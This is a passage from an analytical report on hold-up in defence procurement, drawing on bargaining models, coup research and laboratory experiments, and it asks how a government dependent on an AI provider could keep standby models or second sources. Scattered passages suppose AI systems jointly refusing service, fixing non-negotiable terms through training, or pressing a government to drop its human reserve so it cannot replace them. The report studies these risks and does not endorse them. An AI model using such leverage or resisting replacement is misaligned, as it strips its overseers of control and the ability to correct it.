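| Standby model ready in one month | 300 | 150 | 50 |
| Standby model with a 10% chance of joint refusal | 530 | 265 | 165 |

If *L* is greater than *M*, the provider has to make the concessions. A company that would lose 600 in future profits could not hold up a government with a fully reliable standby model. The formula gives −150, so the government could demand better terms worth 150.

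Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein support an equal split when the main pressure to settle is the risk that an outside event will end the talks. Every improvement in the government's position then reduces the concession. For example, cutting the replacement time from 24 months to 12 would lower *M* from 2,600 to 1,400 and the concession by 600.

If the government could instead choose to replace the provider at any time, replacement would be an outside option, and *M* would only cap the demand. Suppose the costs of a long dispute would lead the two sides to settle on 800. Cutting the replacement time from 24 months to 12 would not change the settlement, because the cap would be 1,400, still above 800. The standby model would lower the settlement, because it reduces the cap to 300 or 530. A reserve could lower it even while *M* remained above 800, by making the dispute less costly for the government.

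Either side may also be able to impose a settlement. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell 1996) models bargainers who can do this by legal, military or political means, and who each know only their own cost of doing so. If a government could use emergency powers to take over a company for 500, it would have no reason to concede 2,600. Commanders can also use force, and a government may misjudge how much that would cost them.

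### A provider with nothing to lose

A provider that would lose nothing from dismissal still gets only half of *M* under an equal split. Once it has an offer of 1,300, it could lose that offer by holding out for more. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, builds a bargaining model on the intuition that whoever has the larger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough.

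The provider could get much more if it lost almost nothing from delay. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe bargaining in which each side loses a fixed sum for every round without agreement. The side with the smaller loss gets the whole gain, or all of it except what it would lose by waiting one round. A government that loses 100 a month would concede almost the full *M* to a provider that loses 5. If a reserve could do 96% of the work, the government would lose only 4 a month and would have the advantage instead. Real negotiations are unlikely to depend on such a small difference, but the example shows why a provider's own monthly losses matter as much as what it would lose from dismissal.

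A provider could also claim nearly all of *M* by making a final offer that it could not withdraw. Binmore and his co-authors doubt that bargainers can usually do this, since the other side can ignore a threat that would not be worth carrying out. A general, for example, can call an offer final and later change his mind. An AI system might be different if its training had fixed its terms and neither the developer nor the government could quickly retrain it, though this is an inference. Such an offer would also be risky for the provider, because if it turned out to exceed *M*, both sides would lose.

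Bargaining can also fail when the parties are uncertain how binding a commitment is. In a model by Crawford (1982), which Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein summarise, bargainers state their demands before they know how much they will lose by backing down. Talks sometimes end without agreement, and increasing the loss from backing down does not necessarily make this less likely.

### The value of a second source

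A government can reduce its replacement time by paying for a second source before any dispute begins. *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) models this for a new weapon. The developer first produces the weapon under a government contract, and a second manufacturer then bids against it for the remaining units. The developer has an advantage because production becomes cheaper with experience, and it also has private information about its costs. The government could buy a different weapon, but at a higher cost.

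Suppose the developer can now build a missile for 7, the second manufacturer could build it for 9, and the alternative weapon costs 14. Without the second manufacturer, the developer could charge almost 14. In an auction, it has to bid below 9. The government saves about 5 per missile even if the second manufacturer never builds one.

The developer might exaggerate its costs to get better terms in its first contract. According to *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve*, under the cheapest contracts that give the developer a reason to be truthful, the government stops buying the new weapon if the developer reports high costs. That threat presumably works only if the government has the alternative weapon.

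One weapon can limit the price of another similar one, even without a formal competition. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) found that over about 25 years the Pentagon had arranged very few formal competitions between different but similar systems. Much more often, they competed through the budget. If one system became too expensive, the service buying it could order fewer units, cancel it, or buy more of the other system.

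A substitute force can strengthen a government's bargaining position even if it is less capable and more expensive than the original. Beladi and Mukherjee (2008), in *Strategic bi-sourcing*, show that a manufacturer can profit from making some of its own parts even when an outside supplier makes them at a lower cost, because this reduces the supplier's price. By the same reasoning, a government could benefit from a reserve that did 40% of the work at a high cost, because the reserve would reduce the concessions the original force could demand. Planners who judged the reserve only by its performance in the field would miss this benefit.

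Keeping two suppliers in business also has drawbacks. Each gets less practice when they share the orders, and the newcomer has to pay to enter the market. In a model with both problems, *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* finds that splitting production lowers the government's total expected cost in some cases but not all. Theoretical work cited in *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* suggests that sharing production also gives suppliers strong incentives to collude unless they are unsure of each other's costs.

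The formula gives a rough estimate of a second source's value. If the provider has nothing to lose and the parties split the gain equally, the standby model with a 10% chance of joint refusal reduces the concession from 1,300 to 265. If the government expects a 5% chance of such a dispute each year, it should be willing to pay about 52 a year to keep the model ready. It might pay more because the model would also protect against technical failures.

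### Why a monopolist may invite a rival

A sole supplier can sometimes gain from a second source as well. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, consider a monopolist whose customers must pay to set up its product. The customers worry that it will then raise the price, and it cannot guarantee that it won't. The monopolist can earn more by committing itself to future competition if setup costs are large, but can typically earn just as much without that commitment if they are small.

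Suppose a defence system lasts three years, is worth 100 a year to the government, costs 60 a year to supply and costs the government 110 to install. Together the two sides would gain 10. But the government expects the developer to charge the full 100 in the second and third years, so it would gain nothing from those years. It would therefore install the system only if the developer gave it the first year free and paid it 10 as well. A developer that made such offers could attract customers who took the money and never used the system.

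If the developer instead licensed a rival to compete from the second year, the price would fall to 60. The government would expect to gain 80 over the last two years and would pay up to 70 in the first. The developer would make a profit of 10 on a sale it might otherwise have lost. But if installation cost only 50, the developer could win the contract without a rival by charging 50 in the first year.

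A company trying to sell a government an AI system that would take years to replace might face the same problem. It could have good commercial reasons to help keep a competitor's model ready as a replacement, because the government might otherwise refuse to depend on the company's system.

### Why paying once does not end the demands

A government that pays is still dependent on the provider, which can make another demand because *K*, *T*, *s* and *v* have not changed. The government could ask the provider to promise that this payment will be the last, but if it could enforce that promise, it could probably have enforced the original agreement.

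Farrell and Klemperer describe a market in which this happens every year. Suppose supplying a customer costs 100 a year and changing suppliers costs the customer 30. A firm values a dollar of next year's revenue at 80 cents, after allowing for interest and the chance that the customer leaves the market. In their model, new customers pay 76 and existing customers pay 106. Existing customers pay 30 more than new ones every year because switching would cost them 30 whenever they did it.

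The existing customer pays 6 a year more than the cost of supply. If those extra payments continue indefinitely, they are worth 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30 today, which equals the switching cost. A buyer that looks ahead will therefore not make extra payments worth more in total today than its switching cost, however many times the seller asks.

The same reasoning applies to *M*. If a government discounts the future at 10% a year and expects to face the same demand every year, it would replace the provider rather than pay more than about 236 a year, which is worth 2,600 today. A government that treated each demand as the last might agree to pay almost 2,600 each time. Ministers who expect to leave office soon could make this mistake knowingly, since their successors would face the next demand.

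Even a far-sighted government could pay more than *M* if replacing the provider would leave it dependent on the new one. Suppose the new provider would be equally hard to replace, would offer no discount to win the work, and would extract concessions worth 1,000 today. Replacing the old provider would then cost 3,600 in total, and the old provider could raise its demands accordingly.

A government can also pay for one more year of service and use that year to prepare a substitute. This could cut the remaining replacement time from 24 months to 12, and *M* from 2,600 to 1,400. A provider that noticed the preparations would have a reason to ask for more now or to insist that they stop.

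Demands of the latter kind can look cheap because they involve no payment. Suppose the provider asks the government to disband its human reserve, which would save money. *M* would rise from 1,640 to 2,600, and under an equal split, the next concession would be 480 larger.

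## Models and statistics of armies that extract concessions

A government cannot easily make its army compete with a rival for next year's work, and an army, unlike an ordinary supplier, can threaten to seize the state. Several economists and political scientists have modelled what soldiers can gain from their bargaining power, mostly from the threat of a coup rather than the threat to withhold service. Both kinds of bargaining depend on whether the army believes the government's promises and on how soon the government could do without it.

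### Paying an army or keeping it small

Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?*, ask how a government should build an army when a stronger army may later overthrow it. According to Amegashie's (2014) summary of their model in *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn*, a government that can commit now to the wage it will pay later pays soldiers an efficiency wage, which is high enough to make them prefer their jobs to the gamble of a coup. A government that cannot make this commitment keeps the army small enough to prevent a coup.

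Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking power would be worth 100 to the officers and that a full-sized army would have a 30% chance of succeeding. A believable promise of pay worth 35 would keep the officers loyal. If they expected only ordinary pay worth 10, the government would have to shrink the army until a coup had less than a 10% chance of succeeding, which would leave the country less protected against other threats.

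When a government starts building a substitute force, its promises of future pay to the existing army become harder to believe. By this model's logic, the government might have to shrink the old army before the new one was ready, leaving the country weakly defended in the meantime.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, object that nobody in Besley and Robinson's model ever attempts a coup, so it cannot explain why coups happen. They count 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, nearly 9% of all leadership changes. They also doubt that an authoritarian ruler would be unable to find the money for the army.

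### Soldiers who expect to lose their jobs

The model in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) does produce coups, and it comes closest to describing an army that learns it will be replaced. In the model, a rich elite can build an army to prevent democracy. If repression fails, the new democracy inherits an army it has no use for. The democracy cannot disband the soldiers for one period, but everyone knows it will do so as soon as it can. It can therefore offer them high wages today but cannot credibly promise them anything for later.

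Suppose a soldier would earn 10 a year under military rule and 2 a year as a civilian in a democracy, and values income 10% less for each year he has to wait for it. Earned indefinitely, these incomes are worth 100 and 20 to him. If he joins a coup, he loses this year's wage, and the coup has a 20% chance of success. The attempt is therefore worth 0.9 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20) = 32.4 to him.

A government that planned to keep the army could match the value of a coup to each soldier by paying him 3.24 a year indefinitely. A government that will disband the army next year has to pay him 14.4 now, because his later civilian income is worth only 18 to him. Even if it spent all its tax revenue on the army, it could pay each soldier only 10, so the soldiers attempt a coup. Both sides would have been better off with steady wages over many years, but the soldiers would not have believed that offer.

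In general, the government can prevent a coup only if

*p* ≤ ((1 − *β*)/*β*) × *w*/(*w* − *a*)

where *p* is the coup's chance of success, *β* is the value today of one unit of income next year, *w* is a soldier's income under military rule and *a* is his income as a civilian in a democracy. In the example, the limit is about 14%. Oil or mineral wealth lowers it. The government has more money to offer, but the soldiers would have still more to gain by taking power.

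Acemoglu and colleagues then add a foreign enemy. The government now needs its army until the enemy stops being a threat, which happens with probability *λ* each year, and this multiplies the limit by (1 − *β*(1 − *λ*))/*λ*. In this model, a stronger need for national defence makes a new democracy safer from its own army, because soldiers can expect the government to keep employing them.

The arrival of a substitute force would have much the same effect on soldiers as the disappearance of the enemy, since in both cases the government no longer needs them. If *λ* instead stands for the chance that the substitute becomes ready in a given year, the same invented incomes give these limits:

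| Average wait until the government can dismiss the army | Highest chance of coup success that it can buy off |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 14% |
| 2 years | 15% |
| 10 years | 26% |
| 20 years | 40% |

A long replacement time raises the maximum concession the provider can extract, but it also gives the provider more years of expected pay, and so less reason to act at once. A government that cuts its replacement time from ten years to one faces more danger during that year but gains bargaining power if it gets through it. This reading extends the model beyond the case it was designed for.

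McMahon and Slantchev question the central step, that soldiers should fear later reform. They argue that a government cannot disband an army overnight, so the continuing threat of a coup should give it a reason to keep paying high wages. This is persuasive if soldiers can see every reform coming and stop it in time. Their fear makes sense only if the government will at some point be able to act faster than they can. A standby AI model that could take over in a day would give much less warning than a new army that trained in public for two years.

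Costa Rica's government formally disbanded its army in 1949, in unusual circumstances, and has never reversed the decision. A short civil war had just decimated the army, leaving it too weak to object. Acemoglu and colleagues give more weight to the country's relatively equal society, because of which its rulers had little reason to build a strong army. In either case, the government did not have to replace a powerful force while depending on it.

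### When a foreign enemy keeps the army loyal

McMahon and Slantchev reach a similar conclusion about foreign enemies with a different model. In it, a ruler appoints a general and gives him resources, and the general then decides whether to attempt a coup. Whoever is in charge afterwards has to face the enemy. A general who overthrows the ruler and then loses the war gets nothing, so a strong enemy makes a coup less attractive.

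In the model, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. Suppose the general's army has a strength of 4 and the ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, so a coup succeeds 80% of the time. Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth 0.5, and he loses 0.1 by attempting a coup. The last column of the table extends the original model to a case where the general hears of a planned substitute force and expects his position to be worth only 0.3.

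| Strength of the enemy | Army's chance of defeating it | Value of a coup | Value of loyalty | Value of loyalty if a substitute is on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 29% | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 17% | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The general attempts a coup when the enemy is weak and stays loyal when it is strong, whether or not he hears about a substitute. When the enemy's strength is 10, he is loyal until he hears about the substitute. A substitute could also encourage a coup if it would help whoever was in power fight the enemy, because the general would then have less to fear from the war that followed.

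In this model, a ruler never has to face a coup if she knows how strong the enemy is. She can appoint a general from a group that does well under her rule, or give him fewer resources than he needs, though this weakens the defence. When only the general knows the size of the threat, she has to rely on her own estimate. If she is fairly sure that the threat is small, she limits the army's resources to keep it loyal, but leaves it badly short if she is wrong. If she expects a large threat, she gives the army more, and the general uses it against her if the threat turns out to be small.

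This suggests building a substitute for the army while a serious foreign threat keeps it loyal. But the army could also demand the most for its service at that time. A general who would never risk a coup during an invasion might still ask for a lot in return for fighting the invader. The models of coups leave out this demand, so a government that relied on them alone could wrongly assume that a loyal army would ask for little.

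Leon (2009), in *Soldiers or Bureaucrats?*, finds that coups are most likely when the risk of war is intermediate. In his model, a politician decides whether the general should concentrate on defence or take part in civilian policy, such as building roads, running airport security or managing banks. If war is unlikely, the politician lets him do the civilian work, because neglecting defence would do little harm, and the general has no reason to rebel. If war is very likely, the general would rather prepare for it than govern. In between, the politician needs a capable army, but the general would still rather govern.

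Leon compares how often countries were at war and how often they had coups between 1965 and 1999. As his model predicts, coups were least frequent in the countries that were at war least often and most often. The pattern also appears when he divides the period into five-year intervals and allows for fixed differences between countries. These are still comparisons of frequencies, and a coup can lead to a war as well as the other way round. The peaceful extreme of his model matters most for the study of hold-up, because there the general gets an important concession without a coup.

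### An army that stays in its barracks

Amegashie models a situation closer to an army withholding its service. An autocrat facing both a possible coup and a popular revolt has to pay the army enough to prevent the coup. That may not be enough to make it fight the revolt, because fighting is a burden on the soldiers. He cites Egypt in 2011, when the army was unlikely to remove President Hosni Mubarak on its own initiative but chose not to use force against the crowds that wanted him gone.

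Amegashie finds that a weaker army can sometimes extract more than a stronger one. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose fighting would leave the army 10 units worse off. If its help raised the autocrat's chance of survival by 50 percentage points, it would fight as long as his survival was worth at least 20 units more to it than his fall. If its help raised his chance by only 20 points, the difference would have to be at least 50 units. The autocrat has to offer the weaker army a larger reward because fighting adds less to its chance of collecting.

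This result depends on a population that is ready to rebel, and Amegashie contrasts it with the models in which stronger armies can demand more. It is still a reason not to let the old force decay while building a substitute, because a government that expects a weaker army to settle for less might have to pay it more to fight at all.

### Dividing the armed forces

Governments usually prepare for a disloyal army by counterbalancing. *Coup Traps* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2005) describes how dictators give the secret police and a presidential guard enough military power to match each other and the regular army, so that no organisation can be sure of winning if it launches a coup. A hired company could serve as one of these forces, and a government could divide an AI-operated force in a similar way by buying AI systems from several developers.

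In the example with the general, if the ruler's guards became as strong as the army, a coup would succeed only half the time, and the general facing an enemy of strength 10 would stay loyal even if he expected to lose part of his position. But strengthening the guards takes time. While the ruler is still recruiting, the general has the same 80% chance as before and already expects his position to get worse, so her attempt to make a coup harder could provoke one.

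The ruler could reduce this danger by strengthening the guards around the capital before she threatens the army's main role. She could also guarantee the officers' ranks and pensions, which would help in the model by restoring the value of loyalty. But officers who doubt her promises about wages may also doubt her promise of a pension. Recruiting in secret would give the army less warning, but intelligence officers would probably notice thousands of recruits.

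Counterbalancing also gives less protection against hold-up than against a coup. A presidential guard can defend a palace, but it could not replace an army that refused to leave its barracks during an invasion. McMahon and Slantchev cite the view that the forces which handle everyday security in most states are of little use in large operations. They add that measures to stop commanders from coordinating may weaken the country's defence. A second force could greatly reduce the concessions the army can extract only if it could do the army's ordinary work.

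### Coup risk and military budgets

If armies extract concessions, a government in greater danger of a coup might spend more on its army, but it might also spend less because every additional officer could lead one. *Grand Extortion* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2006) models both effects and tests the model on global and African data.

In their model, officers can jointly demand a larger budget and threaten to raise the risk of a coup if they do not get it. The government had already chosen the budget that suited it best, so a small increase costs it little, while each further increase costs more. The officers ask for the largest increase that the government would still rather grant than refuse:

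(*z* − *t*)*a* = *kt*²/2

Here *t* is the proportional increase in the budget, and *z* is the proportional increase in coup risk if the government refuses. The government's expected loss from the existing risk is *a*, and *k* measures how quickly extra spending becomes wasteful. The formula uses *z* − *t* because the larger budget pays for more officers, so conceding also raises the risk a little.

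With *z* at 0.5 and *k* at 20, officers could get an increase of 10% if *a* were 0.25 and about 18% if it were 1. But the government may purge them for making the threat. If they thought this danger outweighed any increase below 15%, only officers in the riskier country would make a demand. Collier and Hoeffler therefore expected governments to cut military spending as coup risk rose from a low level, and to increase it once the risk was high.

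Their worldwide data include only successful coups. For Africa they had a fuller list, which the political scientist Patrick McGowan compiled from published reports. From 1960 onward, it includes 82 successful coups, 109 failed attempts and 145 plots that went no further. Because coup risk may affect budgets and budgets may affect coup risk, they estimated the two relationships together.

Worldwide, higher coup risk was associated with lower military spending up to a risk of about 9% a year, and with higher spending above that. A country with average characteristics had a risk of only 1.57%, so few governments were in the range where the model predicts extortion. Higher spending did not detectably reduce the risk.

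In Africa, military spending rose with the risk of plots, attempts or coups at all levels of risk. Higher spending significantly reduced the risk of a successful coup but had less effect on plots and failed attempts. Collier and Hoeffler conclude that African governments were paying protection money and that the payments worked.

The two sets of results are not fully consistent. Successful coups occurred in 5.5% of the African observations and 3% of those elsewhere. The typical African government's coup risk was therefore well below the 9% at which spending starts to rise in the worldwide estimates, though some governments faced much greater risk.

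The method also requires influences on the budget that do not directly affect the risk of a coup. Collier and Hoeffler use neighbouring countries' military spending as one such influence. But if McMahon and Slantchev are right, a threatening neighbour makes a country's own generals more loyal whatever their budget. Some of the reduction in coup risk attributed to the country's own spending could then be due to the neighbour.

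Collier and Hoeffler also consider counterbalancing as an explanation. A government that fears a coup may spend more because it is paying for a presidential guard and an armed police force to keep the army in check. They reject this because governments worldwide respond to coup risk by cutting military spending. Their reason is not very convincing, since most of those governments faced little risk and did not need a second army. The African governments in most danger could have been paying off their officers, arming against them, or both.

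Figures on the number of soldiers also leave it unclear whether armies extract concessions. Collier and Hoeffler found that governments at greater risk of a coup employed fewer soldiers for a given military budget. These governments must have spent more per soldier on equipment or pay, but Collier and Hoeffler could not tell which. Higher pay would look like a concession, while better equipment might let the government manage with fewer people who could turn on it.

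In *Coup Traps*, an earlier draft, Collier and Hoeffler used McGowan's African data and found that high military spending, if it had any effect, might even increase the risk of a coup. They called the draft preliminary, and the later *Grand Extortion* found that spending reduces the risk. Still, they reached these opposite conclusions within a year from largely the same African events, so the later finding must be sensitive to the method. Leon mentions his own earlier research suggesting that coups are most likely when military spending is low by a country's historical standards. That would fit an army that reacts to cuts, though a government short of money may be weak for many other reasons.

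### Concessions made before anyone asks

A government that foresees a threat from its army can pay the army in advance, so the data show no plot or ultimatum. In Besley and Robinson's model, an army on an efficiency wage never rebels. A researcher who compared it with an army that had never thought of rebelling would find no coups in either country. The first country would have a larger military budget, but that could equally be due to a hostile neighbour, expensive new aircraft or a second force. Even the end of the Cold War coincided with higher military spending in Africa, although spending fell worldwide.

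Concessions other than money, such as the roads and banks that Leon's general gets to run, would not appear in a military budget. Records of plots are also flawed, because the only source for a plot that never became an attempt is the government that says it stopped it. Collier and Hoeffler acknowledge in *Coup Traps* that governments may have invented some of these plots to justify removing enemies, and that other plots went unrecorded.

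A more informative test would track an army's pay and privileges after its government acquired a force that could do the same work. If the army had been exploiting the government's dependence, its pay and privileges should shrink even if the foreign threat stayed the same. They might also shrink because the army had less work to do, so the test would have to account for that.

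## Laboratory experiments on using a hold-up advantage

Researchers can rarely tell from a military budget whether a government gave in to its army or had some other reason to spend more. In a laboratory, they can set how much one person depends on another and see whether the second person takes advantage. The experiments in this section did not involve armed forces, but they test the bargaining models' assumption that anyone who can extract a concession will do so.

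### How often people take advantage

In *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) had business and economics students in Stockholm play a game once each, in anonymous pairs. One student, the investor, could spend 60 Swedish kronor to create 100 kronor, about $12 at the time. The other student, the partner, then proposed how to divide the 100. If the investor rejected the proposal, neither got any of the 100, and the investor still lost the 60.

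A selfish partner would offer almost nothing, because the investor would do better to accept 1 krona than to reject it. An investor who expected this would keep the 60 kronor, so nobody would invest if everyone were selfish.

In 14 (35%) of the 40 pairs that could not send messages, the investor still put in the 60 kronor. Their partners offered them 49 kronor on average. The most common offer was 80, which repaid the 60 and split the remaining 40 equally, but five partners offered 20 or less. Investors rejected three of those five offers, even though rejection cost them money. The 14 investors lost 13 kronor on average, while theory predicts a loss of at least 59 for anyone who invests.

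Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the generous offers with a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which many people dislike being better off than the person they are dealing with. When a partner who is already ahead takes one more krona from the investor, the gap grows by two kronor. If each krona of the gap bothers him as much as losing half a krona would, he gains nothing by taking more. Fehr and Schmidt estimated from earlier experiments that about 40% of people feel at least this strongly, and that 30% don't mind being ahead at all.

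A minority of selfish partners can be enough to discourage investment. Suppose three partners in four would offer 80 kronor and the fourth would offer nothing. An investor would then receive 60 kronor on average and only break even, and he would expect to lose money if a larger share of partners were selfish. A government is in a worse position because it cannot spread its defence over many providers and accept the average result.

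People may also become tougher with practice. *A simple economic teaching experiment on the hold-up problem* (Balkenborg, Kaplan and Miller, 2010) describes a classroom game that students play for 10 to 20 rounds, each against a new random opponent. A buyer can spend 500 on equipment that works with only one supplier and brings in 1,500. The supplier can then raise its price by 750. The buyer still gains 250 if it pays, but if it changes suppliers, it loses 500 and the supplier loses 1,000.

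The theory predicts that the supplier will raise the price and the buyer will pay. In later rounds the equipment costs 1,000, so a buyer who paid the higher price would lose 250. The theory predicts that buyers will then stop investing. Balkenborg and colleagues report that students typically learn to play as predicted.

This is weaker evidence than the Stockholm experiment, because the game was designed for teaching and suppliers had to choose between the full increase and none. But the Stockholm students played only once, so they could not learn from experience how much they could get. A contractor that has negotiated with the same ministry for decades has had plenty of practice, although it also has a reputation with the ministry to protect.

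### Promises and threats

In a second version of the Stockholm experiment, the partner could write to the investor before the investor decided whether to invest. In a third, only the investor could write, and the message was sent with the decision to invest.

| | No messages | Investor could write | Partner could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Share who invested | 35% | 64% | 53% |
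| Average offer to the investor (kronor) | 49 | 63 | 70 |
| Investor's average profit (kronor) | −13 | −6 | +9 |

Investors did best when their partners could write to them. Ten of the partners who received an investment had explicitly promised to offer 70 or 80 kronor, and all ten kept their promise. Investors' threats were much less reliable. Nine investors threatened to reject any offer below a stated amount, but five of their partners offered less, and four of those five investors accepted. One of the four accepted 30 kronor after threatening to reject anything below 80.

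With so few pairs, some of these differences could be due to chance. The increase in investment was statistically significant only when investors could write, and the increases in offers and profits only when partners could write.

Ellingsen and Johannesson argue that a concern for fairness strengthens promises but weakens these threats. Suppose an investor has threatened to reject anything below 80 kronor and is offered 50. If he accepts, he loses 10 and his partner gains 50, a gap of 60. If he rejects the offer, he loses 60 and his partner gets nothing, so the gap is the same. Rejecting the offer would therefore cost him 50 kronor without making the outcome fairer.

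In their model, an investor who has made no threat rejects offers below

*x* = 100*a*/(1 + 2*a*)

where *a* is how much he dislikes each krona by which he is behind his partner. If *a* is 1, he rejects offers below 33. If *a* is 4, which describes someone who cares a great deal, he rejects offers below 44. The limit never reaches 50, however strongly he feels. A dislike of going back on his word could raise it, but this would have less effect on someone who cares more about fairness.

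A government that depends on one provider is in the investor's position. If it threatens to replace the provider, the provider may reasonably doubt that the government will accept months of weak defence to punish an unfair demand. The experiment is less informative about a provider's threats to withhold its service, because only the weaker side could make threats. Ellingsen and Johannesson suggest testing what happens when the stronger side threatens, as a kidnapper does. Their results therefore don't show that governments can safely ignore a general's ultimatum.

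The promises might have worked because partners did not want to disappoint expectations they had raised, or because they disliked breaking their word. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. He found that changes in expectations could not account for the effect, and concluded that people value keeping a promise for its own sake. If so, a commander's personal promise could restrain him even when no court would enforce it. But his successor, who made no promise, might not feel bound.

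Communication can also help people avoid misunderstandings. In another experiment, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004, *Is There a Hold‐up Problem?*) had both sides bargain by stating demands, with both getting nothing if the demands added up to more than was available. Without communication, few people invested and many pairs made incompatible demands. When one side could send messages, more people invested, fewer pairs made incompatible demands, and most of the successful agreements were fair. Investors did at least as well when the other side sent the message as when they sent it themselves. Some losses that look like the result of greed may therefore come from each side misjudging what the other will accept.

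The stakes in these games were far smaller than in any defence dispute. The Stockholm partners gave up at most a few dollars by being fair, and Ellingsen and Johannesson leave open whether the results would hold with larger sums or other groups. A company's managers might also feel less free to be generous with their shareholders' money than students do with their own.

It is even less clear what the results imply for AI systems that could withhold a defence service. The participants who held back in these experiments did so because they disliked unfairness or breaking their word. An AI system might have learned something similar from human writing or its developer's training, or it might pursue its objective without that restraint. We would have to test the particular system to find out, and a test with small stakes might not show how it would behave when a government had no alternative.

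### What a contract leads people to expect

A provider that feels cheated may do poor work even when this costs it money. Hart and Moore proposed in 2008 that people judge an outcome against what their contract allowed them to hope for. In their theory, a contract that leaves the price open can cause resentment because one side will usually get less than it hoped for. That side then responds by doing careless work, which is called shading.

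Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested this on 328 students in Zurich, who earned an average of 59 Swiss francs (about $49) for two hours. The students played buyers and sellers and changed partners every round. A product was worth 140 points to the buyer at normal quality, but only 100 if the seller shaded by delivering low quality. Shading cost the seller an extra 5 points, so a seller who cared only about money would never do it. Producing normal quality cost the seller 20 points with 80% probability and 80 points with 20% probability.

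Before anyone knew the seller's cost, the buyer chose between a rigid contract with one fixed price and a flexible contract with a range of prices up to 140. Sellers then competed for the contract in an auction, which set either the fixed price or the bottom of the range. Under a flexible contract, the buyer chose the final price after learning the cost. The price in a rigid contract was too low to cover the higher cost of 80, so if the cost was 80, the two sides could not trade and each received 10 points.

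If everyone cared only about money, the flexible contract would be better for the buyer, because it would allow the same low price when costs were low and would also allow trade when costs were high. The predicted profits in the table follow from the rules of the experiment.

| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when costs were low | 41 | 51 |
| Sellers who delivered normal quality when costs were low | 94% | 75% |
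| Buyer's predicted average profit | 86 | 93 |
| Buyer's actual average profit | 78 | 69 |
| Seller's actual average profit | 18 | 27 |

The auctions produced a minimum price of about 40 under both kinds of contract. When costs were low, buyers with flexible contracts paid more than the minimum in 75% of cases, but they still got worse quality than buyers with rigid contracts. When they paid close to the minimum, more than 40% of sellers deliberately lowered quality. Buyers with flexible contracts had to pay at least 75 to get the quality that buyers with rigid contracts got for about 40.

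These sellers could not demand a higher price or refuse to deliver, so the experiment did not test hold-up directly. But it showed that buyers will pay more than they have to when they depend on a seller's goodwill. A ministry that pays a contractor generously may be doing so for the same reason, even if the contractor has never threatened it.

The behaviour of individual sellers gives the theory more limited support. Of the 68 sellers in the main version, 24 shaded only under flexible contracts, as the theory predicts. Another 27 never shaded, which we would also expect from people who cared only about money. The remaining 17 shaded at least once under a rigid contract, although seven of them did so only once and shaded more often under flexible contracts.

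Fehr and colleagues also ran a version in which the top of the price range was 95 instead of 140. Sellers shaded less, presumably because they had less to hope for. In another version, a random draw replaced the auction but produced similar prices. Sellers were less willing to accept a low price set by the draw than one set by competition, and they now shaded considerably even under rigid contracts.

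This could matter in defence because the Pentagon buys most of its major weapons without competition. A fixed price negotiated with a sole supplier might do less to prevent resentment than one set by bidding. The problem could be worse in wartime, since a vague promise of "fair compensation" for extra work lets a contractor hope for a large payment.

Real contractors can also discuss what a fair adjustment would be. In *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (2011), Fehr, Hart and Zehnder acknowledge that earlier experiments left out realistic features such as informal agreements. An understanding that the price will follow costs might prevent some of the disappointment seen in Zurich, if both sides agree on what the costs are.

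Contracts may also be more useful than some theories suggest when the parties cannot rule out renegotiation. *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) reports an experiment with 960 participants on investments that directly benefit the other side, as when a contractor spends money to make a weapon more reliable for the ministry. People invested significantly more with an option contract, which gives one side the right to trade on agreed terms, than with no contract. Standard theory predicts instead that contracts will not encourage such investments if the parties can always renegotiate.

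Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract may have worked by shaping what each side felt entitled to, as in Hart and Moore's theory. In that case, a defence contract could restrain a provider somewhat even where courts are too slow to enforce it. The contract would offer little protection against a provider that did not care about the original terms.

### Whether an outside option changes the result

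Binmore and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment to test the outside option principle, under which a poor alternative has no effect on a bargain. The principle performed well compared with the conventional method, which treats any alternative as a fallback payoff.

An outside option can also affect how much people invest. Suppose the partner could get 70 elsewhere and the investor can raise the joint gain from 100 to 120. The partner receives 70 in either case, so the investor keeps the whole increase of 20. If the partner had no good alternative and they split the joint gain equally, the investor would keep only 10 of the increase. In theory, a strong outside option for the partner therefore solves the underinvestment problem, even though it leaves the investor with a smaller share.

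The experiment in *Specific investments, holdup, and the outside option principle* (2003) only partly confirmed the principle. When the partner's outside option was good enough to matter, people invested less than the efficient amount the theory predicts. When it was not, hold-up was less of a problem than predicted. The outside option therefore probably affected investment less than the theory implies.

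Sonnemans, Oosterbeek and Sloof (2001), in *On the relation between asset ownership and specific investments*, varied what the investor would get without a deal. In theory, a higher fallback payoff increases the investor's share but not the return from investing more, so investment should stay the same. A good outside option can fix the investor's income at the value of that option, so the investor gains nothing from investing more and may invest less. The results followed this pattern, although people invested more on average than predicted.

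Improving an outside option can also backfire. In an experiment by Morita and Servatka (2014), a seller could pay to improve his alternative to dealing with the buyer. Standard theory predicts that this investment will get him a better deal, but buyers may see it as opportunistic and become less generous, which could leave him worse off than if he had not invested.

A provider might react in the same way if its government began preparing a substitute force or a standby model. That would be another drawback of preparing a replacement, besides the risk that the provider will make larger demands before the replacement is ready. The government might cause less resentment by arranging the substitute before it first depends on the provider and writing it into the original contract. The provider would then expect a competitor from the start and have less reason to see the substitute as a betrayal.

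## Procurement records: prices with one supplier and with two

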